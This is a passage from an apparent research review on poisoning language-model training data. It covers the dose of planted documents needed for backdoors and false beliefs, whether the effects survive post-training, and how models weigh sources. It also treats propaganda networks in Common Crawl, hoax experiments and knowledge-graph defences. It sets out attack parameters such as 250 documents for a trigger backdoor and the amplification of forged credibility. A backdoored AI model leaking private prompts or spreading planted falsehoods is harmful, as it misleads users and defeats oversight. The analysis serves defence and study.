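In Krestnikov's experiment with random errors, this measure gave 59.0%, while the usual comparison of pairs gave 87.4%. The problem does not affect Li's results, because each fact had only two versions, which appeared equally often. It would arise if the forged pages all repeated one claim while the plain pages contradicted one another. The researchers should also test decisions that depend on the facts, as Tian and Rizoiu did, in case scores on direct questions are too close to the maximum to show a difference.

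The most useful result would be the number of plain pages that influence a model as much as one forged page. Researchers could keep the forged version at five pages and add plain pages until the model favoured neither version. If that took eight plain pages, each forged page would have the effect of 8/5, or 1.6, plain ones. This ratio is the missing "effect per exposure" in the estimate of a poisoned page's influence, and researchers could compare it directly with the up to seven repetitions that a page can get for a high quality score. They would need to measure it at several doses, because an advantage that was clear at five pages and absent at 5,000 would show that Slocum's null result came from saturation. If the ratio stayed close to 1 at every dose, imitating a trusted source would matter only for getting text past filters and repeated more often.

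## How much poison is needed, and how long its effect lasts

If a few hundred plain documents can change a large model's behaviour, an attacker has little need to imitate a trusted source. Imitation would help only where plain documents were too few or too weak. Researchers have measured fairly well how much poison a backdoor needs. Experiments on false claims are fewer and smaller, and their results partly conflict.

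### Backdoors depend on a count

Earlier pretraining studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would seem harder to attack, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount.

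The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to create a denial-of-service backdoor. The documents linked a trigger phrase to gibberish, so that a poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the trigger to work, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the trigger disrupted its output about as badly. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

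The team also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the team poisoned the fine-tuning of a finished assistant, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But someone who only publishes web pages would not normally reach fine-tuning data.

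The figure of 250 refers to documents that reach the model, not documents that an attacker publishes. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. If the documents had been collected from the web, a filter might well have discarded them because they were half gibberish. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training data. More complicated behaviour may also need more examples, a question that Souly and colleagues leave to later work.

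General damage to a model follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their training data, *ε*, increased. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly

*C* × *ε*^*a*

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. An attacker who wanted to make a model worse at everything would therefore need a substantial share of its data. A backdoor needs only enough examples to teach one unusual association.

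### Why a false claim may behave differently

A trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned text, so training on clean text never gives the model a different response to it. When the poison is a false claim about a drug or a historical event, the model also trains on pages that give the true version, and a larger training set usually contains more of those pages.

Suppose that a model simply reproduces the balance of its training data, with *n* documents making a false claim and *m* documents contradicting it. Then

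share of false answers ≈ *n* / (*n* + *m*)

For a backdoor, *m* is zero, so the share is 1 however much clean text there is, though *n* must still be large enough for the model to learn the association. For a contested claim, *m* grows with the collection. As an invented example, 250 false pages and 500 true ones give a share of one third. In a collection 100 times larger, with 50,000 true pages, the same 250 false pages make up about 0.5%.

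Some evidence supports this simple picture. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the training data strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, from early in pretraining onwards. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned four models on facts with two conflicting answers. Each model gave the two answers nearly equal probability, for example about 40% each in a small Llama model. When a fact had only one answer, that answer received 60–66%.

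One result from Churina and colleagues fits less well with the idea that frequent repetition in pretraining protects a fact. When they continued training models on false statements, beliefs about concrete, common facts shifted more than beliefs about specialised ones. But their extra training consisted entirely of statements about the chosen facts, with no ordinary web text to contradict the false versions. When all the statements were false, the models' preferences began to shift after roughly 100,000 tokens. The experiment therefore shows how easily new text can overwrite old knowledge, but is much weaker evidence of how false and true pages compete during pretraining.

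### False claims in pretraining experiments

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, who made the earlier calculation about poisoning through Wikipedia, tested whether the effects of poison in pretraining data last into a finished assistant. They trained five models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations and trained them to prefer better answers over worse ones. They tested four attacks, only one of which had no trigger.

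| Attack | Intended effect | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Jailbreaking | Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | Preferring one product, or a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

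The jailbreaking backdoor did change the models, which often became incoherent when the trigger appeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only 5% of the usual data, may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour.

The researchers also reduced the amount of poison, but only for the denial-of-service attack. That attack clearly persisted when poison made up 0.001% of the training data, or about a million tokens. They tested false claims only at 0.1%, so this result doesn't directly show whether false claims would persist at the lower level.

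The 0.1% rate probably overstates how much poison a single claim needed. The belief experiment covered 100 comparisons, half between products and half between facts, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. If each comparison received an equal share of the poison, that share was about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training text. However, each comparison had only 40 training questions, so the models must have seen the same material many times. The test was also fairly lenient, because it compared the probabilities a model assigned to two prepared answers and did not check what the model would write.

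Medical misinformation is a harder case because ordinary text contradicts much of it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) inserted false medical information into a popular training dataset. According to a summary from NYU Langone, the New York medical centre, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Tian and Rizoiu note that the clinicians who rated harm did not know which model had written each passage. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the corrupted models still performed well otherwise, so ordinary tests might not have revealed the problem.

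This result shows that small amounts of plausible falsehood can matter in a field with plenty of accurate text. But 0.001% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens would be 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. It can also be a large share of the text on one subject. If a disease accounted for 0.01% of a dataset, poison amounting to 0.001% of the whole would equal a tenth of the dataset's text on that disease.

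Graf and colleagues varied the amount of poison and the size of the model. Their poisoned passages praised Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each rivalry, they tested each model on 20 new pairs of statements that were identical except that the company names were swapped. They counted how often the model gave the attacker's version a higher probability. Unpoisoned models did so for 52–55% of pairs, which is nearly neutral. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, first in the pretrained models and then after instruction tuning on clean conversations.

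| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.01% poison | Pretrained, 0.1% poison | Tuned, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the largest pretrained model, a hundredth of the poison still produced more than half the effect. The lowest rate, 0.001%, also seems to affect larger models more, but the same rate gives them more poison because they train on more text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.001% was roughly 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

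The results look more like those for backdoors when the poison is measured in tokens rather than as a share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at the 0.01% rate, and the 709-million-parameter model on about 284,000 at the 0.001% rate. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model was trained on 11 times as much text. With ten times as much poison in each, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The match is less close for two other models. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points after about 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by only 11.2 after 520,000.

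The amount of poison may therefore matter more than its percentage for some beliefs as well, at least before post-training. This is consistent with the simple formula, because few web pages directly state that Renault is more comfortable than Citroën. The near-neutral scores of the unpoisoned models suggest that little other text consistently contradicted the poisoned passages. The result could be quite different for a well-documented fact.

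The experiments also repeated each poisoned passage many times. Each experiment used only 40 passages, so at roughly 50 tokens per passage, the largest model would have seen each one about 260 times at the lowest poisoning rate and 26,000 times at the highest. A real campaign would need many copies or variations, and would lose some of them to duplicate removal.

### What later training removes

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 14%. In that model, the remaining effect also depended little on the original amount of poison, at 2.3 points for the lowest rate, 3.3 for the middle one and 2.6 for the highest. With 20 test questions for each rivalry, differences this small could be noise.

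The format of the poisoned text mattered only after tuning. Graf and colleagues compared chats, questions with answers, and unlabelled text, and all three shifted the pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18 to 19 points. After tuning, 2.6 points of the shift remained for chats and 2.2 for questions with answers, while unlabelled text had no positive effect (−0.3). This is the most reassuring result about the risk of belief manipulation, because ordinary web prose most resembles the unlabelled text.

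Tuning may not have erased the preference. The researchers tested the pretrained models in the same format as their poison but the tuned models in a chat format, so some of the measured drop could come from the change in format. Tuning also had a weaker effect in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where false preferences survived it in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their poison used a chat layout throughout, but their models and post-training data were also different, so comparing the two studies does not show which difference explains the results.

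Further training does not reliably remove a falsehood from a model if the new text never mentions the subject. Tian and Rizoiu planted false capitals in a model and then trained it on text that left out the affected countries. Answers that began with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals did suppress the false answers. However, Tian and Rizoiu used far higher doses than a web attacker could expect to achieve. False documents made up 21–35% of the training text in the small-model runs for which they report a share.

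Some details may fade while the general impression remains. In the same researchers' bushfire experiment, models trained on the false posts gradually reported the figure of 183 less often, with the count falling from 22 of 48 replies to 3, but the numbers that replaced it were also too high. When the researchers checked the replies against thresholds of 50 and 100, wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text also reached 68 wrong results, so the false posts explain only part of the problem.

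Backdoors can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they had too few cases to explain why. They did not test whether their backdoors survived realistic post-training.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that earlier studies of persistence tested what chatbots write, not whether a poisoned AI agent would take a harmful action after completing its later training.

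Model size may affect backdoors and planted beliefs differently. Zhang and colleagues found that their context-extraction backdoor was stronger in larger models after post-training, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted product preference. Post-training may be less likely to remove a backdoor whose trigger is absent from its data than a preference that affects ordinary answers. But Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of size in their other attacks, including the other two backdoors, so the pattern is uncertain.

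Extending either trend to commercial models would therefore be unwise. The largest model that either team trained had 7 billion parameters, while StepFun's model with source labels has 196 billion. Commercial developers also use much longer post-training than a few passes over example conversations. Longer post-training could remove more of a planted preference, but a larger model might learn the preference from fewer examples.

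### When credibility could tip the balance

Imitating a trusted source adds little to a backdoor attack once the poisoned text is in the training set, because no more reliable account of what the trigger means competes with it. Looking credible could still help a page pass the filters that select training data. Doubling a page's chance of passing would halve the number of pages an attacker had to publish. But the filters tested so far respond mainly to ordinary fluent prose, which an attacker can write without forging a source.

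For a contested claim, the possible benefit is larger. If a model treated each forged page as equal to *w* plain pages, the formula would become

share of false answers ≈ *wn* / (*wn* + *m*)

and the false claim would reach an even split at *n* = *m* / *w*. With 1,000 true pages and *w* = 1.6, for instance, an attacker would need 625 forged pages instead of 1,000 plain ones. If a high quality score also made each forged page appear seven times while the true pages appeared once, about 90 would be enough. These are illustrations, since nobody has measured *w* in pretraining and repeated copies are probably worth less than new pages.

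Under the same formula, credibility can achieve only so much. An attacker who invents a story about an obscure person or a new product may face no rival pages, and plain text should then be enough. Against 100,000 accurate pages about a common vaccine, the attacker would need more than 60,000 forgeries even with a *w* of 1.6. Credibility is most likely to change the outcome between these extremes, on subjects covered by a few dozen or a few hundred pages that disagree.

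## What existing models and real campaigns show

No one has yet measured how many plain pages it takes to match the influence of one forged page in pretraining. Researchers can still test released models and search training data for text from real propaganda campaigns. Studies from 2026 show clearly that a trusted source's name affects a model's choices while it reads, but they provide much weaker evidence about training.

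### How finished models choose between sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or organisation, such as someone's nationality. They attributed each table to a fictional government agency, newspaper, social media account or private person, then asked which detail was correct. Because the subjects and sources were fictional, the models could not rely on prior knowledge of them. The researchers showed the models 7,440 of these conflicts, each in both orders.

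To isolate the effect of the source, they compared each model's answers with and without the attributions:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Here A is the detail in the first table. A positive result means the first table's source helped its claim more than the second table's source helped the rival claim.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution (government agencies and newspapers) to both kinds of individual (private people and social media accounts). Across all the models, government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, although the researchers had simply stated those figures in the prompt, which an attacker could also do.

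But in this test, an attacker would have gained more by repeating a claim than by attributing it to a better source. When two social media accounts gave the same table and a government agency contradicted them, every model switched to the accounts' version, and preferences shifted by an average of 34 percentage points. The models also switched when a single account's table appeared twice, with an average shift of 30 points, although the repetition added no new source. Naming both accounts above a single table shifted preferences by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's version.

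*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers by asking which story in a pair of news stories had higher journalistic standards. The two stories had the same meaning but were labelled with the names of different real publishers. The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the publishers similarly.

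The team then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same news. For each event, a model chose one of three articles. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models often chose according to the name rather than the article. They chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to be biased did little to change their preference and sometimes strengthened it.

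Khan and colleagues also tested whether models treat a publisher the same way under different names. The models usually ranked an outlet's name, web address and social media accounts similarly when these looked alike, but could fail to do so when they looked different. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X, @apfactcheck. The researchers warn that impersonators could exploit this reliance on resemblance. They did not test lookalike addresses, so it is unknown how much an impersonator would gain.

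*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to everyday use. The researchers gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. Each model searched the web and chose from up to ten results at a time. A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. This let the researchers compare results from different sites that met the same requirements. They rotated the order of the results so that position would not affect the comparison.

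Every model preferred some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. Song and colleagues tested whether a preferred site could outweigh a better result by looking at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other and the model chose only one. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the median model chose the worse result 68% of the time. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

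Preferred sites might still have had advantages that the list of requirements missed, so the researchers swapped the sources of two equally suitable results and left their titles and text unchanged. All 12 models chose an item more often when it was attributed to the preferred source. The increase was 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for research papers and 3 to 24 for hotels.

Another test suggests that the web address matters most. Song and colleagues hid the addresses and the source names in the text, then restored the addresses first and the names second. Restoring the addresses produced more than 80% of the total effect in nine of the 11 models compared. This would limit forgers, because anyone can write a famous name on a page, but a search tool normally shows the page's actual address. However, the addresses had already identified most of the sources before the names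 were restored, so names might matter more to a model that sees no addresses.

### Why a preference in reading says little about training

These experiments show that an assistant reading web pages may choose a forged page over one that is equally good or better if the forgery passes for a trusted page. That choice does not show that the model learned more from the trusted source during training.

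In all three studies, the models compared items that were already in the prompt, each with a source label. In ordinary pretraining, a model sees no such labels and doesn't choose between items. A model could also learn from thousands of pages about the BBC that it has a good reputation, but still learn no more from a BBC article than from an anonymous one.

To test one simple explanation for the preferences, Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name occurred with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining collections. The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had many matches but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had fewer and ranked high. This rules out only a crude form of association, and the researchers say they have not identified the cause.

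Post-training seems to contribute to these preferences. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two models built from the same Llama model but trained differently afterwards. Song and colleagues created a preference themselves by training three small models on 5,000 pairs of products from made-up retailers. They rewarded the models for choosing the product that better met the request, and varied how often that product came from one particular retailer. They then tested the models on equally suitable products.

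| Share of training pairs in which the retailer had the better product | How often the models later chose that retailer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% |

This resembles the earlier experiments with random tags and invented newspapers, in which a source gained influence once it had a record of agreeing with other text. Here the record came from post-training examples of good choices, and someone who only publishes web pages does not control those examples. The experiment also measured which retailer the models chose, not how much they learned from its pages.

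The models relied on the source partly to fill in missing information. When a request specified a price but the product page did not give one, some models reasoned that a preferred retailer was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 percentage points in all five models the team tested. A familiar name may therefore help a forger most on pages that omit important information.

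### Propaganda in a public web archive

For evidence about training, researchers have to look at the text that developers collect. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, did this in its April 2026 report *Pravda in the pipeline*. The lab searched Common Crawl for pages from known influence campaigns, then tested whether a large language model could reproduce them.

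The main campaign studied was the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the network had 150 sites and collected material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own. It also cited a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Pravda is therefore mainly a test of whether publishing in volume works, rather than whether forging sources does.

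In November 2024, Common Crawl's entire archive contained 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site. A year later, it contained about 40,000. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from Poison Fountain in six crawls. DFRLab suggests that Common Crawl's software had begun to treat the Pravda domain as more valuable. Links from other sites could have contributed. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia articles that cited the network, but neither report measures how links affected the crawler.

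Forty thousand pages is a lot for one campaign but a very small share of Common Crawl's archive. If Pravda's pages passed filters at the same rate as the ordinary English pages that Zhang and colleagues tested, about 13,000 would remain after FineWeb's filters, 19,000 after C4's, and only a few hundred after DCLM's. Removing duplicates could reduce these numbers further, because the network republishes text from other sites.

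DFRLab predicts that this material will "almost certainly skew" later models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit does not test that prediction. DFRLab bases its concern partly on the figure of 250 documents from the study by Souly and colleagues, but that figure is for installing a backdoor, not for changing a model's answers about a contested claim.

DFRLab looked for signs that articles had been in the training data of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training. The researchers gave the model an article's opening sentence and checked whether it continued with the original text.

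| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Could the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| English Pravda pages | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Not properly testable, as most are newer than the model's training data |
| RT article about laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| RRN, a site run by the Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 captured pages | No |
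| Glassbridge news pages | Captured, but with no article text in those checked | No |
| Chinese state broadcaster's press release, linked to Glassbridge | Captured | Yes, almost word for word |

RT, a Russian state broadcaster, publishes under its own name, so it got its article into the training data without imitating anyone. The article promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab attributes the model's near-perfect recall of it to the repeated captures, and some pipelines keep a copy from each crawl. Other websites may also have republished the article.

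Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign, is a much better example of forging. It has cloned real news outlets, including Bild, the Guardian and Le Monde, by copying their page designs and publishing fabricated articles at addresses that closely resembled the real ones. However, DFRLab tested only RRN, a news site the campaign ran under the site's own name, so its results cannot show whether Common Crawl captured the cloned newspapers or whether any model learned from them. The question may become more pressing, because NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian impersonation of trusted media rose 850% in a year.

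Even for RRN, a failure to reproduce the pages is weak evidence that the model never trained on them, because models are most likely to recite passages they have seen many times. They can also learn a claim from many different documents without memorising any of them, which is how Slocum and colleagues planted false facts. DFRLab writes in a heading that Doppelgänger "has made little progress in compromising LLMs", but the test supports only the narrower conclusion that a page's presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a model has learned it.

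By contrast, the RT result is good evidence that the article was in Llama's training data, but a model that can finish a propaganda article from its first sentence may still call the story false when asked about it. DFRLab did not compare Llama's answers with those of a similar model not trained on the article.

The model's knowledge also ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its pages, and DFRLab describes the model as roughly two generations behind the leading systems. The researchers chose it because few base models of that size are public. Meta filtered the training data, and outsiders cannot determine exactly which documents remained.

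The results for Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media content under other names, depended on how its pages loaded their text. The news pages used scripts, so the archived copies that DFRLab checked were empty. Archived copies of paid press releases on the same domains did contain text, and the model could reproduce one from the state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. But companies usually send press releases to many websites, and DFRLab credits its image of this one to PR Newswire, a commercial distributor. The model may well have learned the text from a copy outside the network.

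### The dispute over Pravda's effect on chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argued in March 2025 that the Pravda network was already influencing chatbots. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

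An earlier NewsGuard audit is more relevant to forging because some of the 167 websites it covered posed as local American newspapers, with names such as the "Boston Times". Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* reports that 31.75% of 570 answers repeated one of the sites' false stories. The figure falls to 26.7% without the 29 answers that repeated a story with a disclaimer. The audit did not compare these stories with similar ones on sites that did not pose as newspapers, so it cannot show whether the disguise helped.

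*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, challenged NewsGuard's conclusions. The researchers criticised the March audit for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure prompts designed to bypass safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots from locations in Britain and Switzerland, with four repetitions of each prompt in each country.

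Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes an automated system that generated questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a research organisation, instead tested topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

| Study | Test | Main result |
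|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, ten chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 answers from four chatbots | 5% supported disinformation and 8% cited Pravda sites |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions, nearly 90,000 answers from five models | Fewer than 10% of answers matched propaganda narratives |
| GDI | Subjects with little coverage, 128 relevant answers from each of two models | 70% and 71% of answers repeated contested or false claims |

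The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Greene and Shapiro found even lower rates for normal questions about Ukraine than for questions drawn from propaganda. Chatbots may also have improved. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse, according to NPR's own account (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

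Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which reliable information is scarce. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 14 responded to prompts from NewsGuard and 20 to the team's prompts about very specific claims in Pravda stories. Prompts about broader, widely debunked claims produced none. Only four of the 34 answers used Pravda links to support a false claim. Most of the others treated the claims with caution, but about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of a set of conflicting reports.

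The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, examined how often chatbots cited Russian state media (Maristany de las Casas, *Talking points*, 2025). According to a summary by Ridl, a publication about Russia, the chatbots linked to pro-Kremlin sources far more often when asked about NATO and peace talks than when asked about Ukrainian refugees.

The data-void explanation is convincing, but it does not rule out deliberate manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that a successful campaign should produce Pravda citations across many kinds of question. But a campaign might succeed only where it has little competition, as one would expect if a false claim's influence depends on its share of the available text. The researchers also acknowledge that someone may create a data void artificially. Their 13 prompts, all submitted on one day, are too few to show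 how often campaigns succeed in data voids.

These audits do not show whether false answers came from web search or from training data. The chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web, and a link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found the page while answering. A false answer without a link could come from either source. To tell which, researchers would need to ask the same questions with web search turned off, and compare models trained before and after the false pages appeared.

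Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a more recent campaign, in which an Israeli-funded organisation presented itself as an American think tank to push chatbots towards pro-Israel arguments. Its website published about a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, in nine days. None of the 73 reports published in one two-day period named an author. The article gives no measurements of the site's effect on chatbots, so the case shows that people fund this kind of imitation but not that it works.

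### An invented championship and an invented disease

Individual hoaxes are easier to trace from a false page to a chatbot's answer, because nobody else has written about the invented fact. In a 2026 article on a personal website, Stoner describes inventing a world championship for the card game 6 Nimmt! and claiming to have won it. An official-looking website carried a press release about the victory, and a new paragraph in the game's Wikipedia article cited that website. Several chatbots then named Stoner as champion.

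Stoner meant this to test retrieval, and the answers came from chatbots that used web search. The two pages appeared to confirm each other, although both came from the same person. But Stoner did not try a plain page without the press release or the Wikipedia citation, and the chatbots might have repeated the claim from that page too, since very few other pages addressed the question.

Stoner also predicts that later models will learn the false championship title in training, which is possible but has not been shown. The Wikipedia paragraph stayed up from early 2025 until the article's publication, long enough to enter many of the copies that developers download, but the claim might appear in them too few times for a model to learn it. A simple test would be to ask a later model about the championship with web search turned off.

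The second hoax was designed with model training in mind. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much screen time. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team posted two fake studies on a preprint server, a site where researchers share papers before peer review. Both studies have since been removed.

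Osmanovic Thunström explained her reasoning in the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She knew that many models learn from Common Crawl and thought that they would give more weight to a researcher at a university, so she invented a researcher and a university. She also mentioned the condition, bixonimania, in blogs. When she described the symptoms to chatbots, they named bixonimania only after she had ruled out more common conditions and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of screens.

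Her account does not establish that the chatbots learned about the disease in training. She says they picked up the blogs and preprints "immediately", which fits retrieval better than training. She also notes that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time. The interview mentions no tests with web search turned off.

The case also doesn't show that the fake university made a difference, because there was no version of the papers without it for comparison. The papers also contained obvious warnings. One said that the whole study was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. A system that weighed credibility carefully should have rejected them. The chatbots may have used the papers because nothing else described the condition.

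A peer-reviewed journal article later cited one of the fake papers and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, but the interview includes no comparison of their answers before and after it.

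## Defences that inspect text or limit a source's influence

Anyone who read the bixonimania papers closely would have seen that they were fake. But *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review of risks to health systems, calls expert screening of training data impractical and prohibitively expensive because there is so much data. So developers need defences that work without human readers. Some compare claims with a record of known facts. Others limit how much influence any one source can have, since false pages will still get in.

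### Comparing claims with known facts

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) acknowledges that the quality filtering in its own curation pipeline can leave misinformation in the training data. Alber and colleagues showed that a little false medical text can make a model more harmful, and they built a check for the model's answers instead of its training data.

The check uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two terms and the relation between them, such as "drug, treats, disease". A program picks out the medical statements in an answer, converts each one to this three-part form and flags it as possibly harmful if it has no match in the graph. NYU Langone reports that the check ran in near-real time and caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation.

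*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, gives the check an F1 score of 85.7%. This score combines recall, the share of harmful content caught, with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a recall of 91.9%, this implies a precision of about 80%, slightly below the 81.3% stated in the review. About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm.

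False alarms would probably make up a much larger share of the flagged statements in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer. If half the statements in the test were harmful, the check flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 10 of every 1,000 statements were harmful, it would catch nine of them but also flag about 223 harmless ones. A hospital might accept that many warnings if a second check could dismiss most of them with little effort, but a developer could not simply delete everything flagged.

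A respectable-looking source does not help a false claim pass this check, because the program examines only the claim. The graph would presumably have contained no entry for bixonimania, so the check would have flagged it. The check would also flag a real disease too new to be in the graph. It cannot assess claims such as "Boeing is better than Airbus", which no database of facts can settle.

*Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade article, presents knowledge graphs as a means of independent verification. The graphs are independent of the model, but an attacker may still be able to influence them because developers build many of them from published medical papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate whether an attacker could corrupt the graphs with generated text. Forged credibility matters more here than in web filtering,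 because a fake paper that passes as real research could corrupt the record used to check other claims. The journal article that cited a bixonimania paper shows that such material can reach the published literature.

The simplest tests did not distinguish Poison Fountain's deliberately faulty code from real code, even though code seems easier to check than other text because a computer can test whether it runs. Zhang and colleagues found that 99.7% of the faulty code had valid syntax. 3.0% of it tried to load software components that the researchers could not identify, compared with 10.0% of genuine code. References to nonexistent functions in Python's standard library were about equally common in both, at 3.4% and 3.8%.

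The more common fault was misusing a real function, which affected 57.9% of the code documents that people audited. Finding such errors requires knowing what the code is supposed to do. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking program behaviour and factual claims as well as the functions that code uses, but they did not test a system that does all three.

Language models could do some of this work, but the six in the same study agreed far less with the human auditors than the humans did with one another. Their scores, 0.16 to 0.57, are on a measure called kappa, which adjusts for chance:

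κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

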